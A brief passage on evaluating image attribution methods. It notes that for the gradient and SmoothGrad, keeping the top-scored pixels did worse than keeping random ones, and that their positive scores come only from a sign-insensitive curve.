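All five methods are above the floor of zero in the published table. But for the gradient and SmoothGrad, keeping the highest-scored pixels was worse overall than keeping random ones. Their positive areas come entirely from the other curve, where the signs of the scores don't matter.
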